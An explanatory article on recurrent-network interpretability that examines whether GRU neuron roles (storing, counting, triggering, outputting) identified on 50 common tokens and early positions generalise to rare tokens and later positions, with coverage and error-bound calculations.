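# Whether neuron roles found on common inputs hold for rare inputs and longer positions in recurrent models

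## Recurrent models, neurons, token frequency and position

A recurrent model is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time. After each element, it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. In the simplest designs, this list is all it carries forward from the input. To understand how such a model works, researchers try to find out what the individual numbers do. For example, one number might store the identity of a word until the model has to output it, while another might count steps by increasing slightly at each one.

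Researchers usually find neuron roles on common words and in the first few positions of a sequence, because most of the data lie there. In *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe four roles in a model with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens (words or other units of text). They identified these roles using the 50 most common tokens and positions 1 to 13. Experiments on common inputs do not show whether the same neurons do the same job for a rare word or at position 40.

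### One update rule for every step

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write the general form of a recurrent model as

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector that represents the token at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step, and $f$ is the update rule. The weights inside $f$ stay fixed after training, so the model applies the same rule at every step. An output layer turns $h_t$ into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

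The simplest rule, which Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) give in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, is $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V x_t)$. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. This rule computes every coordinate afresh at each step, so a value is hard to hold still. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues introduced, adds gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state survives:

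$$z_t = \sigma(U_z h_{t-1} + W_z x_t + b_z)$$

$$r_t = \sigma(U_r h_{t-1} + W_r x_t + b_r)$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + W_h x_t + b_h)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned weights. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

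The *update gate* $z_t$ has one value for each coordinate of the hidden state. A coordinate keeps its old value when its gate is near 1 and takes its new value from the *candidate* $\tilde{h}_t$ when its gate is near 0. Each coordinate of $h_t$ is therefore a weighted average of its old value and a candidate value between −1 and 1, so a coordinate that starts in that range stays in it. The *reset gate* $r_t$ sets how much each old coordinate contributes to the candidate. If the reset gate is near 0 everywhere, the candidate depends only on the current token, as if the sequence had just begun.

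If a neuron's update gate stays at 0.99, the original value has a weight of 0.88 after 13 steps and 0.37 after 100. Over a short sequence, the neuron would seem to store values almost perfectly.

Papers define the update gate in two opposite ways. Cho and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and the documentation for *GRU* in the PyTorch software library all multiply the old state by $z_t$, as above, so a high gate keeps the old value. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) swaps the weights $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$, so a high gate brings in the new value. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) also uses the swapped form, as does Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi's study of what hidden units do, *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016). The two forms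 are equally powerful, since flipping the sign of the gate's weights turns one into the other. But a reader who applies a finding such as "the update gate of these neurons is close to zero" to a paper that uses the other form may get it backwards.

For efficiency, PyTorch multiplies by the reset gate $r_t$ after applying the matrix $U_h$, whereas the equations above multiply by it before. A neuron's reset gate therefore scales what the neuron receives in PyTorch's version, but what it passes on to the others in the equations above. Chung and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the two versions perform equally well, but a claim about *which* neurons' reset gates matter still has to specify the version.

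An LSTM (long short-term memory) network has a second vector, the cell state, alongside its hidden state. Separate gates control how much old content the cell keeps, how much new content enters it and how much of it the cell passes to the rest of the network. A state-space model such as Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023) updates its state linearly, $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$. The layer's current input determines $A_t$ and $B_t$, whereas the gates of a GRU also depend on the previous hidden state.

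Mamba runs a separate recurrence in each channel (a coordinate of the layer's input), and each channel has its own small state vector. The nearest thing to a neuron is therefore a channel or, in the later Mamba-2, a head, which groups several channels. According to *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), Mamba-2 multiplies the old state by a decay factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, so a factor near 1 preserves the past.

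### Neurons, roles and the evidence for them

A *neuron* in a GRU is one coordinate of the hidden state, such as the 17th number in $h_t$, followed across all steps. A *neuron role* is a claim about what a neuron or a small set of neurons does, such as "these 40 neurons store the token that the model must output later." Many roles belong to sets because recurrent models spread information across many neurons. Ming and colleagues found that a single word generally changes the values of almost all neurons in the hidden state, and that one neuron may respond strongly to a set of words.

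Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBase*, define each neuron role as a function that labels every symbol of the input. To test whether a network that completes database queries detects the keyword SELECT, they label each letter of that word 1 and every other symbol 0. They then measure how closely the neurons' values follow the labels, using a correlation for individual neurons and a classifier for groups.

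The classifier is a small separate model. A researcher runs the recurrent model on many sequences, records its hidden states, labels each one by whether the token is waiting for output, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. If the classifier also predicts well on new states, the information is present in the neurons, but the recurrent model may not use it. Lee and colleagues point out that the classifier's weights are trained independently, so it may pick up a pattern that plays no part in producing the output.

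An *intervention* addresses this gap. The researcher changes the values of chosen neurons during a run, lets the run continue and compares the output with that of an untouched run. The new values may be zeros, or the values that the same neurons had at another step or on another input. If overwriting a supposed counter with its value from one step earlier makes the model output its word one step late, the counter's value evidently matters for the timing. Interventions can also mislead. Setting forty neurons to zero may create a hidden state that no real sentence produces, and the model may then perform badly for reasons that have little to do with the neurons' role.

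Evidence from classifiers and interventions depends on the inputs used. A classifier fits the states in its training set, and an intervention reveals an effect only in the runs where researchers tried it. Other methods are even more selective. Kádár and colleagues, for example, study a unit by collecting the contexts that produce its highest values. This helps in forming a hypothesis about the unit but reveals little about what it does on the remaining inputs.

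### Why rare tokens and late positions have so little data

A *token type* is an entry in the vocabulary, and a *token occurrence* is one appearance of it in the data. The word "the" is one type with many occurrences. According to Zipf's law, how often a word appears is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often.

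This is partly because nearly every English sentence needs words such as "the" and "of" whatever its subject, while "isthmus" comes up only when somebody is discussing one. There are several competing explanations for why the curve has this particular shape.

Applied strictly to a vocabulary of 20,000 types, the law predicts that the 50 most frequent account for about 43% of all occurrences, close to the 48% that Lee and colleagues report for their 50 tokens. It predicts that the rarer half of the vocabulary accounts for less than 7%. Cho and colleagues' translation data had the same imbalance. They kept the 15,000 most frequent words in each language, which covered about 93% of the text, and replaced all others with a single token for unknown words, so the model never received the rarer words as distinct inputs.

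A neuron's role is hard to measure on rare words. Ming and colleagues estimate a neuron's response to a word by averaging the neuron's change over all occurrences of that word. The error of this average shrinks with the square root of the number of occurrences, so, other things being equal, the estimate for a word with 4 occurrences is 50 times noisier than for a word with 10,000. Researchers often respond by leaving out rare cases. When Kádár and colleagues plot how much each part of speech and each grammatical relation contributes to their model's sentence representations, they include only labels with at least 500 occurrences, which is statistically sensible but leaves the rarer labels unexamined.

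The number of observations at a position is the number of sequences long enough to reach it, so it never increases from one position to the next. Position 20, for example, exists only in sequences of at least 20 tokens. Late positions can therefore have few observations.

Lee and colleagues' task makes late target positions even rarer. They took pairs of consecutive lines from books and song lyrics, picked one token at random from the second line and trained the model to produce that token at its original position. If every token in the line is equally likely to be picked, position 20 is the target for only one in 20 lines of 20 tokens, so even long lines mostly supply earlier targets.

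Developers of large language models often cut their training text into pieces of equal length. If each piece has 2,048 tokens, the data contain as many observations at position 2,000 as at position 1, and none beyond position 2,048.

### Three ranges of input

The *analysed range* is the set of tokens and positions on which researchers identified and confirmed a neuron's role. The *trained range* is the set of all tokens and positions the model was trained on, and is usually much wider. Inputs outside the analysed range therefore include some that the model was trained on and some that it was not.

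Lee and colleagues' model usually works on inputs that it was trained on but that were not analysed. It put the requested token in the requested position 98.5% of the time on one dataset and 98.1% on the other. Tokens outside the common 50 make up about 52% of the second dataset, so even if every error fell on them, accuracy on them would still be around 96%.

That figure doesn't show how the model gets them right. Training rewards a correct output regardless of which neurons produced it. The model may represent a rare token in neurons other than those assigned the role, or spread it across many more neurons, so the role can fail to hold for rare tokens even when the model's output is correct.

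The average can also hide failures on individual tokens. On the strict Zipf curve, the rarest 3,600 or so of 20,000 types together account for 1.9% of occurrences, so a model could fail on all of them and still score 98.1%. Researchers who want to test a neuron's role on a rare token should first check that the model handles that token.

The model itself may fail on inputs it never trained on. These include positions past the longest training sequence, tokens absent from the training data, and pairings of a familiar token with a familiar position that never occurred in training. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) offer an explanation for failures at positions past the training length. The output at each step depends on the current token and the hidden state. In ordinary text, the tokens at position 5,000 look much like those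 at position 500, but the hidden states may not. A model trained on sequences of length $T$ is trained only on the states that arise within $T$ steps, and it is not guaranteed to perform well on other kinds of states. In a small Mamba-2 model with a training length of 2,048, they found that the standard deviation of the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048.

A recurrent model applies the same rule at every step, but the states it acts on can drift, and a neuron's effect depends on the rest of the state. A role that holds at position 5 therefore may not hold at position 5,000.

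A recurrent model can keep working past its training length. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on 256-token sequences to recall what followed an earlier appearance of the same token. It still answered perfectly on sequences of about a million tokens.

For rare tokens and later positions within the trained range, the question is therefore whether the neurons named in a role are still responsible when the model gives the right output. Beyond the trained range, one has to ask first whether the model still gives the right output, and only then whether the same neurons are responsible. If the model and the role both fail at position 5,000, the role may still be correct for position 5.

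## The worked case: four neuron roles found on 50 common tokens

Lee and colleagues studied a task they call token positioning. The model receives a line of text, then a token, then a number, and has to write a new line with the token at the position given by the number. If the input ends in "moon" and 3, the third token of the output has to be "moon". The model is free to choose the other tokens.

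The task comes from work on acrostics, texts that hide a message in a regular pattern, such as the first token of each line. Shen, Tai and colleagues built a generator that lets users specify the pattern, described in *Controlling sequence-to-sequence models* (2019). According to Lee and colleagues, that work showed that a transformer, a type of model with access to its whole input at every step, almost always puts the requested token in the requested position. Lee and colleagues wanted to know how a plain recurrent model, which lacks that access, does nearly as well.

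### A requested token at a requested position

Their model consists of two GRUs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the input one token at a time. The requested token arrives at step $t=-1$ and the requested position, $T$, at step $t=0$. No special symbol separates them from the preceding line of text. The decoder starts from the encoder's last hidden state, $h_0$, and updates it once for each output token. At each step, an output layer scores all 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the model outputs the highest-scoring token, and that token becomes the decoder's next input.

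The decoder uses the same weights at every step, so a change in its state or inputs must make it write "moon" at step 3 and not at step 2. Its inputs are the words it has just written, which might help it track its position. Lee and colleagues replaced all of these words with random tokens, and the model still put the requested token in the right position 98.0% of the time. The hidden state must therefore contain nearly everything the task needs, both which token to write and how many steps remain.

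The training pairs of lines came from the Gutenberg book dataset and the lyrics website Lyrics Freak. The input was the first line of each pair followed by the request, and the target output was the second line. The training objective gave the requested token no extra weight. The model presumably learned to follow the request because the request reveals one token of the second line, while the model has to guess the rest.

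The model's accuracy of just over 98% held across several random initialisations. An LSTM in place of the GRU averaged 97.5%, and a model that handled several requests at once reached 95.2%.

Before the 2023 study identified four kinds of neurons, its first author had found two kinds in a master's thesis on a GRU autoencoder, a model trained to reproduce its input in order (Lee, 2020). These were storage neurons, which hold the token, and count-down neurons, which hold the position.

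### How the researchers searched for neurons

The search has three stages. The first turns a hypothesis about a role into a classification problem. To test whether some neurons store the requested token "i", for example, the researchers label hidden states from runs that request "i" as positive and those from runs that request other tokens as negative. They then train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that multiplies each neuron's value by a learned weight, adds the results, and classifies the state as positive if the sum is above a threshold. They consider the hypothesis plausible if the classifier's accuracy is higher than 95% and reject it otherwise.

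They then use recursive feature elimination to find the neurons that matter most to the classifier. It trains the classifier, discards the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeats this with the rest until only a small set is left. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping too many neurons rather than too few, because later stages can remove those that do not belong.

The 95% threshold is less demanding than it sounds. In the example described, the figure is accuracy on the training data. A classifier with many weights can separate a few examples by chance, so this stage is weaker for rare tokens. The threshold also means little if one class is much larger than the other. If one state in 50 is positive, a classifier that always predicts "negative" is right 98% of the time.

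The second stage checks whether the model itself depends on the selected neurons. It uses a method called integrated gradients, which gives neuron $i$ the score

$$\text{score}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state at some step and $F(x)$ is the probability that the model will output the requested token at step $T$. The baseline $x'$ is a reference state, often all zeros. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the state moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$. The derivative measures how much a small change in neuron $i$ would change the probability at each point on this line, and the integral averages this effect. Multiplying the average by $x_i - x'_i$, the neuron's total change, gives its contribution. The contributions of all neurons add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the total change in probability.

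The derivative at $x$ alone can be misleading. Suppose the probability depends on one neuron through $F(x) = \sigma(10x - 5)$. At $x = 1$ the probability is 0.993 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.07, so the neuron seems unimportant. But at $x = 0$ the probability is 0.007. Integrated gradients gives the neuron a score of 0.987, which is the whole difference between the two probabilities.

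The researchers discard neurons with low scores. The scores still depend on the choice of baseline, and the model may never produce the states along the straight line.

In the third stage, the researchers intervene on the remaining neurons and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. This stage provides the strongest evidence for a role because it is the only one that changes what the model computes.

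### The four roles

The table lists the four roles and the results of the interventions.

| Role | Share of neurons, per token | Intervention and what the percentage measures | Lyrics Freak | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | 15–25% | Set to zero at step $T-1$: requested token still correct | 10.7% | 20.0% |
| Storing | 15–25% | Replace with values from the previous step: requested token still correct | 87.9% | 83.3% |
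| Counting | about 20% | Set back by 1, 2 or 3 steps: requested token late by the same number of steps | 99.9%, 99.9%, 99.3% | 99.5%, 99.3%, 98.9% |
| Triggering | 15–25% | Copy values from step $T-1$ to a step 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps earlier: requested token early | 99.8%, 96.4%, 91.2%, 84.1% | 94.2%, 93.0%, 91.4%, 90.4% |

The fourth role, outputting, also involves about 20% of the neurons. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% when Lee and colleagues set these neurons to zero, and stayed at 99.9% when they set all the other neurons to zero instead.

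**Storing neurons** hold the requested token from step $-1$, when the model reads it, to step $T-1$, one step before the output. Their values hardly change in between. Lee and colleagues illustrate this by projecting the neurons' values onto two dimensions for the ten most common tokens, with 500 samples each.

Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from about 98% to 10.7% on lyrics and 20.0% on books, so accuracy clearly depends on them. Some of the remaining accuracy may be due to chance, because all 50 tokens are very common and the model would sometimes have written the right one in that position without any request. A rare token would almost never appear there by chance, so the same 10.7% accuracy on rare tokens would suggest that some of the stored information had survived.

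The second intervention on storing neurons replaced each neuron's value with its value from the previous step. Accuracy remained high, which Lee and colleagues take as confirmation that the values stay roughly constant. But accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points below the model's usual level, so the small changes between steps seem to matter somewhat.

The classifier shows that the storing neurons contain the token's identity, and setting them to zero shows that the model needs them, but possibly for something other than the token's identity. The published table has no comparison with a random set of neurons of the same size. It also has no swap test, in which the researcher replaces the storing neurons' values with those from a run that requested a different token. If the model then wrote that other token, this would be direct evidence that it reads the token's identity from these neurons.

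**Counting neurons** track how many steps remain before the output. To find them, Lee and colleagues labelled each hidden state with this number, $T - t$. Step 3 of a run with $T = 5$ and step 4 of a run with $T = 6$ both have the label 2. When the model reads the requested position, the values of these neurons drop sharply, and they drop further for a later position. They then rise by a roughly constant amount at each step. The values therefore start lower for position 8 than for position 3 and take more steps to reach the same high value, at which point the model produces its output. Some counting neurons jump up and then slowly fall instead.

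The steady rise appears in the group's average. Lee and colleagues note that an individual neuron's value does not seem to correlate strongly with the count. Earlier researchers had found that GRU neuron values were irregular and that counting was much easier for LSTMs. A count spread over a group of neurons would help explain these findings.

The evidence for counting is the most convincing of the four because the intervention has a precise predicted effect. An arbitrary disturbance might ruin the output, but it is unlikely to delay the right token by exactly three steps in 99% of runs. Most of these success rates are higher than the model's overall accuracy, possibly because the common tokens and early positions in the analysis are easier for the model than the average request.

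A counting neuron's value must stay between −1 and 1, so it cannot keep rising by the same amount at each step forever. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) suggests that a small GRU's counting steps would become negligible for large counts.

**Triggering neurons** change abruptly at step $T-1$, one step before the requested token appears. Lee and colleagues found them with a classifier that separates hidden states at step $T-1$ from those at earlier steps. This method can also pick out counting neurons, since they reach their extreme values at the same step.

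The published triggering results are for requests with $T = 6$. The researchers copied the triggering neurons' values from step 5 into step 4, 3, 2 or 1, and the token usually came early. On lyrics, the success rate fell from 99.8% for step 4 to 84.1% for step 1. This drop may occur because the triggering neurons' effect depends on the rest of the hidden state, which differs more from the step 5 state at earlier steps. If so, the same test with $T = 13$ might give lower rates for the earliest steps.

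**Outputting neurons** give the requested token its high score at step $T$. The output layer computes the score of token $A$ by multiplying each neuron's value by a fixed weight for that token and adding the products. The outputting neurons are those with the largest products, and their values tend to be close to −1 or 1.

Setting these neurons to zero was almost certain to remove the token from the output, because the researchers had chosen them for contributing the most to its score. The reverse experiment is more informative, because the 20% of neurons they kept could also have given other tokens high scores, but the requested token still had the highest score 99.9% of the time.

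### How the triggering neurons release the stored token

The stored token has to influence the output at step $T$ and at no earlier step. Lee and colleagues explain this through the GRU's two gates. Since random input tokens barely affected accuracy, they simplify the equations by leaving out the input, and they leave out the constant bias terms as well:

$$z_T = \sigma(U_z h_{T-1}), \qquad r_T = \sigma(U_r h_{T-1})$$

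$$\tilde{h}_T = \tanh(U_h(r_T \odot h_{T-1})), \qquad h_T = z_T \odot h_{T-1} + (1 - z_T) \odot \tilde{h}_T$$

The outputting neurons have to change a lot between steps $T-1$ and $T$, or the token would already have appeared at step $T-1$. They therefore need a low update gate $z_T$, so that their new values come from the candidate $\tilde{h}_T$. For these values to depend on the stored token, the storing neurons have to contribute to the candidate, so they need a high reset gate $r_T$.

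Lee and colleagues propose that the triggering neurons both close the update gate of the outputting neurons and open the reset gate of the storing neurons. Before step $T-1$, the same neurons help hold the token back. To test this, the researchers masked every neuron except the triggering ones at step $T-1$. The sum $U_z h_{T-1}$ then became negative for the outputting neurons, which brings their update gates close to 0.

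They also tried the opposite, masking only the triggering neurons, and report the following averages for the token "i":

| Gate | Triggering neurons intact | Triggering neurons masked |
|---|---|---|
| Update gate of the outputting neurons | 0.067 | 0.410 |
| Reset gate of the storing neurons | 0.860 | 0.594 |

The outputting neurons take about 93% of their new value from the candidate. Masking the triggering neurons lowers this to 59% and also reduces the storing neurons' contribution to the candidate.

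In the simplified equations, a hidden state of all zeros would put every gate at 0.5. Masking the triggering neurons, which are at most a quarter of the hidden state, moved both gates roughly three quarters of the way to that value. The triggering neurons therefore account for most of the effect on the gates in this example, as Lee and colleagues conclude, though other neurons also contribute.

The explanation has two weak points. The experiment with random tokens justifies leaving out the input but not the biases, and a large bias could keep a gate open or closed whatever the triggering neurons do. The explanation also depends on where the reset gate acts. In PyTorch's version of the GRU, the reset gates of the outputting neurons would matter instead, so a replication in PyTorch would need to measure those.

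### Which tokens and positions the evidence covers

The 50 tokens that Lee and colleagues analysed make up 48% of the data, and positions 1 to 13 make up 75%. But those tokens are only 0.25% of the vocabulary, so this coverage supports claims about much of the data but not about most words. The findings are worded more broadly. For example, the one on storing neurons refers to "each token, regardless of its position".

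Some of the evidence covers even fewer cases. The projection of the storing neurons covers ten tokens, the triggering results are for requests with $T = 6$, and the gate values in the table above are for "i", one of the most common words in song lyrics.

Each token has its own set of neurons for each role, and the sets can overlap. For example, a neuron may store the token until step $T-1$ and help output it at step $T$. If the four sets for a token did not overlap, they would take up 70% to 90% of the hidden state.

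The storing sets of different tokens must overlap too. Each of the 50 sets contains 15% to 25% of the neurons, so the average neuron belongs to about ten of them. No group of neurons is reserved for "i", so "i" must differ from the other tokens partly in the values that these shared neurons take.

Nobody has identified a storing set for the other 19,950 tokens. The study suggests that a token such as "isthmus" also has a small, fixed set of storing neurons, but does not identify them. A researcher could search for that set or test whether the sets found for common tokens also matter for "isthmus".

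The difficulty varies by role. Counting could plausibly work the same way for every token, since the number of steps left does not depend on the token. If the counting sets of the 50 common tokens were nearly identical, a researcher could test that shared set on rare tokens. Finding storing neurons requires the whole search, but outputting neurons are easy to find for any token the model can produce, because the method requires only the output weights and the hidden state at step $T$.

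A neuron's number also identifies a role only within one trained model. Retraining the same design from a different random start will generally give the 17th neuron a different role. Testing the original sets on new tokens therefore requires the original trained weights. With a newly trained model, researchers must first repeat the search on common tokens.

### Later studies of storing and counting

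There appears to be no published test of these four roles on rarer tokens or later positions. The closest later studies train new models on simpler tasks.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs of different sizes to repeat up to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols. They replaced the part of the hidden state that supposedly held the token at a given position with the same part from another run, and checked whether the output changed accordingly, a test missing from the storing results above. The swap worked every time in models with 1,024 neurons and 91% of the time with 512, but only 18% of the time with 256 and never with 64 or 48.

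In the largest models, the update gates froze particular neurons at particular positions, so these neurons acted much like storing neurons. The smallest models used the same neurons for every position and stored each token at a different scale, using smaller values for later tokens. Whether a GRU has separate storing neurons may therefore depend on its size. None of the 30 symbols was rare, so the study does not show whether a large model treats rare tokens the same way as common ones.

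In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) studied counting by training five simple tanh networks with 128 neurons to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then output an end token. Hidden states with the same number of steps left were close together regardless of how many copies the network had to make, with an average distance about a sixth of that between states one copy apart. When Dräger shifted the hidden state at the end of a copy to match a state with one copy fewer to go, the network stopped one copy early with exactly the right output in 94.4% of new sequences.

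This supports the idea that recurrent networks count down the remaining steps for outputs of up to 32 symbols, well beyond position 13. But the shift changed the whole hidden state, so the experiment does not show that a particular fifth of the neurons does the counting. The networks had also trained on outputs of these lengths.

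## Stating the claim and measuring what the data cover

"The storing neurons also work for rare tokens" could mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

The *shared-neuron claim* is that the neurons found for one token do the same job for another. If a certain fifth of the hidden state stores "moon", the same fifth stores "isthmus", only with different values. The *own-neuron claim* is that "isthmus" also has a small, fixed set of storing neurons, but perhaps a different one. The *mechanism claim* is only that the model handles "isthmus" by the same steps, holding the token, counting down and releasing the token when the count runs out. This claim would be true even if the model held "isthmus" as a faint pattern across the whole hidden state, with no small set of storing neurons.

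If the shared-neuron claim is true for all four roles, the own-neuron claim is also true. If each token has four sets of neurons that interact in the same way, the mechanism is the same. Neither implication holds in reverse. If a researcher sets the storing neurons of "moon" to zero and the model still writes "isthmus" correctly, that is evidence against the shared-neuron claim but not against the other two. The own-neuron claim is harder to refute, because a search that finds no small set for "isthmus" may have failed for lack of data.

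Lee and colleagues make the own-neuron claim for tokens, writing that each token "has its own four types of neuron sets". For positions they make the stronger shared-neuron claim, describing the neurons that store a token as fixed regardless of its position. The neurons that hold "moon" for a request at position 3 should therefore also hold it at position 13 and, if the claim is taken literally, at position 40. They also make the mechanism claim, because they explain how the model does the task by the interaction of the four sets.

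Finding that "moon" has a different storing set at position 40 would contradict the study, but finding that the storing set of "moon" is useless for "isthmus" would not.

The same ambiguity comes up when researchers compare models instead of inputs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, gives five things it could mean for two language models to have the "same" circuit. The parts may do the same job wherever they are, sit in the same place, appear at the same point in training, interact with other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space.

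Trott then studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that draw information from other tokens, and looked for ones that attend to the previous token. Across nine training runs at each of four model sizes, these previous-token heads emerged at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their location in the network varied much more. Whether these models have "the same" heads therefore depends on whether "the same" refers to function or location. Similarly, two tokens may both have storing neurons without having the same ones.

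Trott also points out that a general claim needs a population, which is the full set of cases the claim covers, and a sample that represents it. For a claim about a neuron's role, the population is a set of inputs. The 50 most common tokens don't represent the whole vocabulary, because they are all at one extreme of its frequency range.

### Coverage by types, occurrences and pairs

The 50 analysed tokens cover 0.25% of the vocabulary by type but 48% of the data by occurrence, and positions 1 to 13 cover 75%. A request consists of a token and a position, so coverage also depends on how the two combine. Lee and colleagues give no figure for requests that fall in both ranges, but the two shares set limits:

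$$0.48 + 0.75 - 1 = 0.23 \;\le\; \text{share of pairs covered} \;\le\; 0.48$$

The upper limit holds because every covered pair contains one of the 50 tokens. The lower limit is the share left if no pair has both a less common token and a later position. Less common tokens appear in 52% of the pairs and later positions in 25%, so together they would exclude 77% of the data and leave 23%.

If a token's frequency were independent of its position, the share would be $0.48 \times 0.75 = 0.36$. This is a reasonable middle guess, but some words are more common at certain positions. For example, lines of lyrics often begin with "I" or "and", which would push the share up, while common punctuation at the end of long lines would push it down. Anyone with the dataset can count the pairs directly.

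Coverage is also tiny when measured by distinct token-position pairs. Fifty tokens at 13 positions make 650 pairs, which is 0.16% of the 400,000 that would be possible if requests went up to position 20.

The triggering results, which are for position 6 only, cover much less of the data. If the 13 positions were equally common, each would hold about 6% of the data, and the 50 tokens at position 6 would make up about 3%, again assuming independence.

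All these percentages depend on what counts as "the data", which the study's main text does not define. The data could be all tokens in the output lines, those in the input and output lines together, or only the tokens the model was asked to place. The study also reports only one pair of figures for its two datasets, books and lyrics, which probably differ in vocabulary and line length.

The choice can matter a great deal, because each line supplies one request whatever its length, but longer lines supply more token occurrences. Suppose half the lines in a dataset have 5 tokens and half have 25. Of every 30 token occurrences, 18 are at positions 1 to 13, or 60%. But if each line supplies one request at a random position, those positions account for 76% of requests, because they include all requests from short lines and 13 in 25 from long lines.

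Some vocabulary entries may never occur in training, so the size of the vocabulary can also overstate what the data cover. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), an account of training a 120-billion-parameter language model, reports that a large group of the 131,072 tokens in the vocabulary never occurred in the corpus, including numerals in Indic scripts and tokens for tabs and Windows line endings in code. The developers added text that contained the missing code tokens. If they had trained on the original corpus, a neuron role could have failed on these tokens simply because the model had never learned them. Researchers should therefore count each token's occurrences in the training data before treating the whole vocabulary as the trained range.

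### What the overall accuracy adds

The worked case has no intervention results for rare tokens or late positions. The model's overall accuracy covers both, however, so it limits how often the model can fail on them.

At 98.5% accuracy, 1.5% of requests fail. If all of these failures occurred beyond position 13, which covers 25% of the data, the error rate there would be $1.5/25 = 6\%$. If they all occurred on tokens outside the common 50, which make up 52% of the data, the error rate on those tokens would be $1.5/52 = 2.9\%$. The table repeats the calculation for the other dataset, where accuracy was 98.1%.

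| Part of the data | Share | Highest average error at 98.5% | Highest average error at 98.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens outside the 50 | 52% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Positions beyond 13 | 25% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| Both, if frequency and position are independent | 13% | 11.5% | 14.6% |

The last row is the least certain because requests that combine a less common token with a late position could make up between 0% and 25% of the data. If they made up 1.5% or less, the model could fail on all of them.

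The calculation assumes that the test requests had the same mix of tokens and positions as the data behind the 48% and 75%. It also assumes that the model whose neurons the researchers examined had the reported accuracy. Lee and colleagues write that accuracy "can reach" 98.5% and 98.1%, so that model may have been slightly less accurate.

An average error of 2.9% can still hide complete failure on the rarest tokens. Under a strict Zipf's law, all types rarer than rank $m$ together account for a share of about

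$$\frac{\ln(20{,}000/m)}{10.48}$$

of occurrences, where 10.48 is the sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{20{,}000}$. This share equals 1.5% when $m$ is about 17,100. At 98.5% accuracy, the model could therefore fail on all of the rarest 2,900 types, compared with the 3,600 already mentioned for 98.1%.

Real vocabularies only roughly follow the law. In this one, the top 50 tokens make up 48% of the data instead of the predicted 43%, so the other tokens make up less than predicted. If that shortfall is spread evenly over them, the number of types that could fail unnoticed rises to about 3,200.

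A simple remedy is to compute accuracy for each type and average over types, so that "isthmus" counts as much as "the". A model that failed on 2,900 types would score 85.5% by this measure.

Even perfect accuracy on every type would not show which neurons are responsible, since the model could store "isthmus" differently from "moon" and still output both correctly. A wrong output does not show that a role has failed, either. The storing neurons may hold "isthmus" correctly until step $T-1$, while the output layer, trained on few examples of the word, gives it too low a score.

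### What a clean result on 50 tokens can show

A researcher can learn about the other 19,950 tokens by checking whether the role holds for a random sample of them. The researcher needs to define failure before testing, for example as accuracy staying above 50% when the storing neurons are set to zero.

Suppose the role passes on all $n$ tokens drawn. If it failed for a share $p$ of types, the chance of drawing $n$ tokens without hitting a failure would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives this result at least a 5% chance satisfies

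$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples of more than 30, with the caution that zero observed events do not show that a drug never causes the effect.

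If 50 randomly drawn types showed no failures, the failure rate would be below about 6% with 95% confidence, so up to about 1,200 of the remaining types could still fail. Testing 300 types without a failure would lower the limit to 1%, or about 200 types, and testing 3,000 would lower it to 0.1%, or about 20. One failure among the 50 would raise the limit from 6% to about 9%.

Lee and colleagues tested 50 tokens, and the classifier for the storing role was more than 95% accurate on every one. But the 6% limit does not apply, because they chose the tokens by frequency, and frequency might determine whether a token has storing neurons. The result would have been the same if only the 50 most common tokens in the vocabulary had them, so it is compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100% among the rest.

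Drawing *occurrences* at random would be a poor solution. Of 50 occurrences picked from the data, about 24 would be of the 50 common tokens, and most words would have almost no chance of selection. If the role held on all 50 occurrences, we could limit the share of occurrences on which it fails, but we would learn little about the share of types. Testing a claim about words in general requires giving each type an equal chance of selection.

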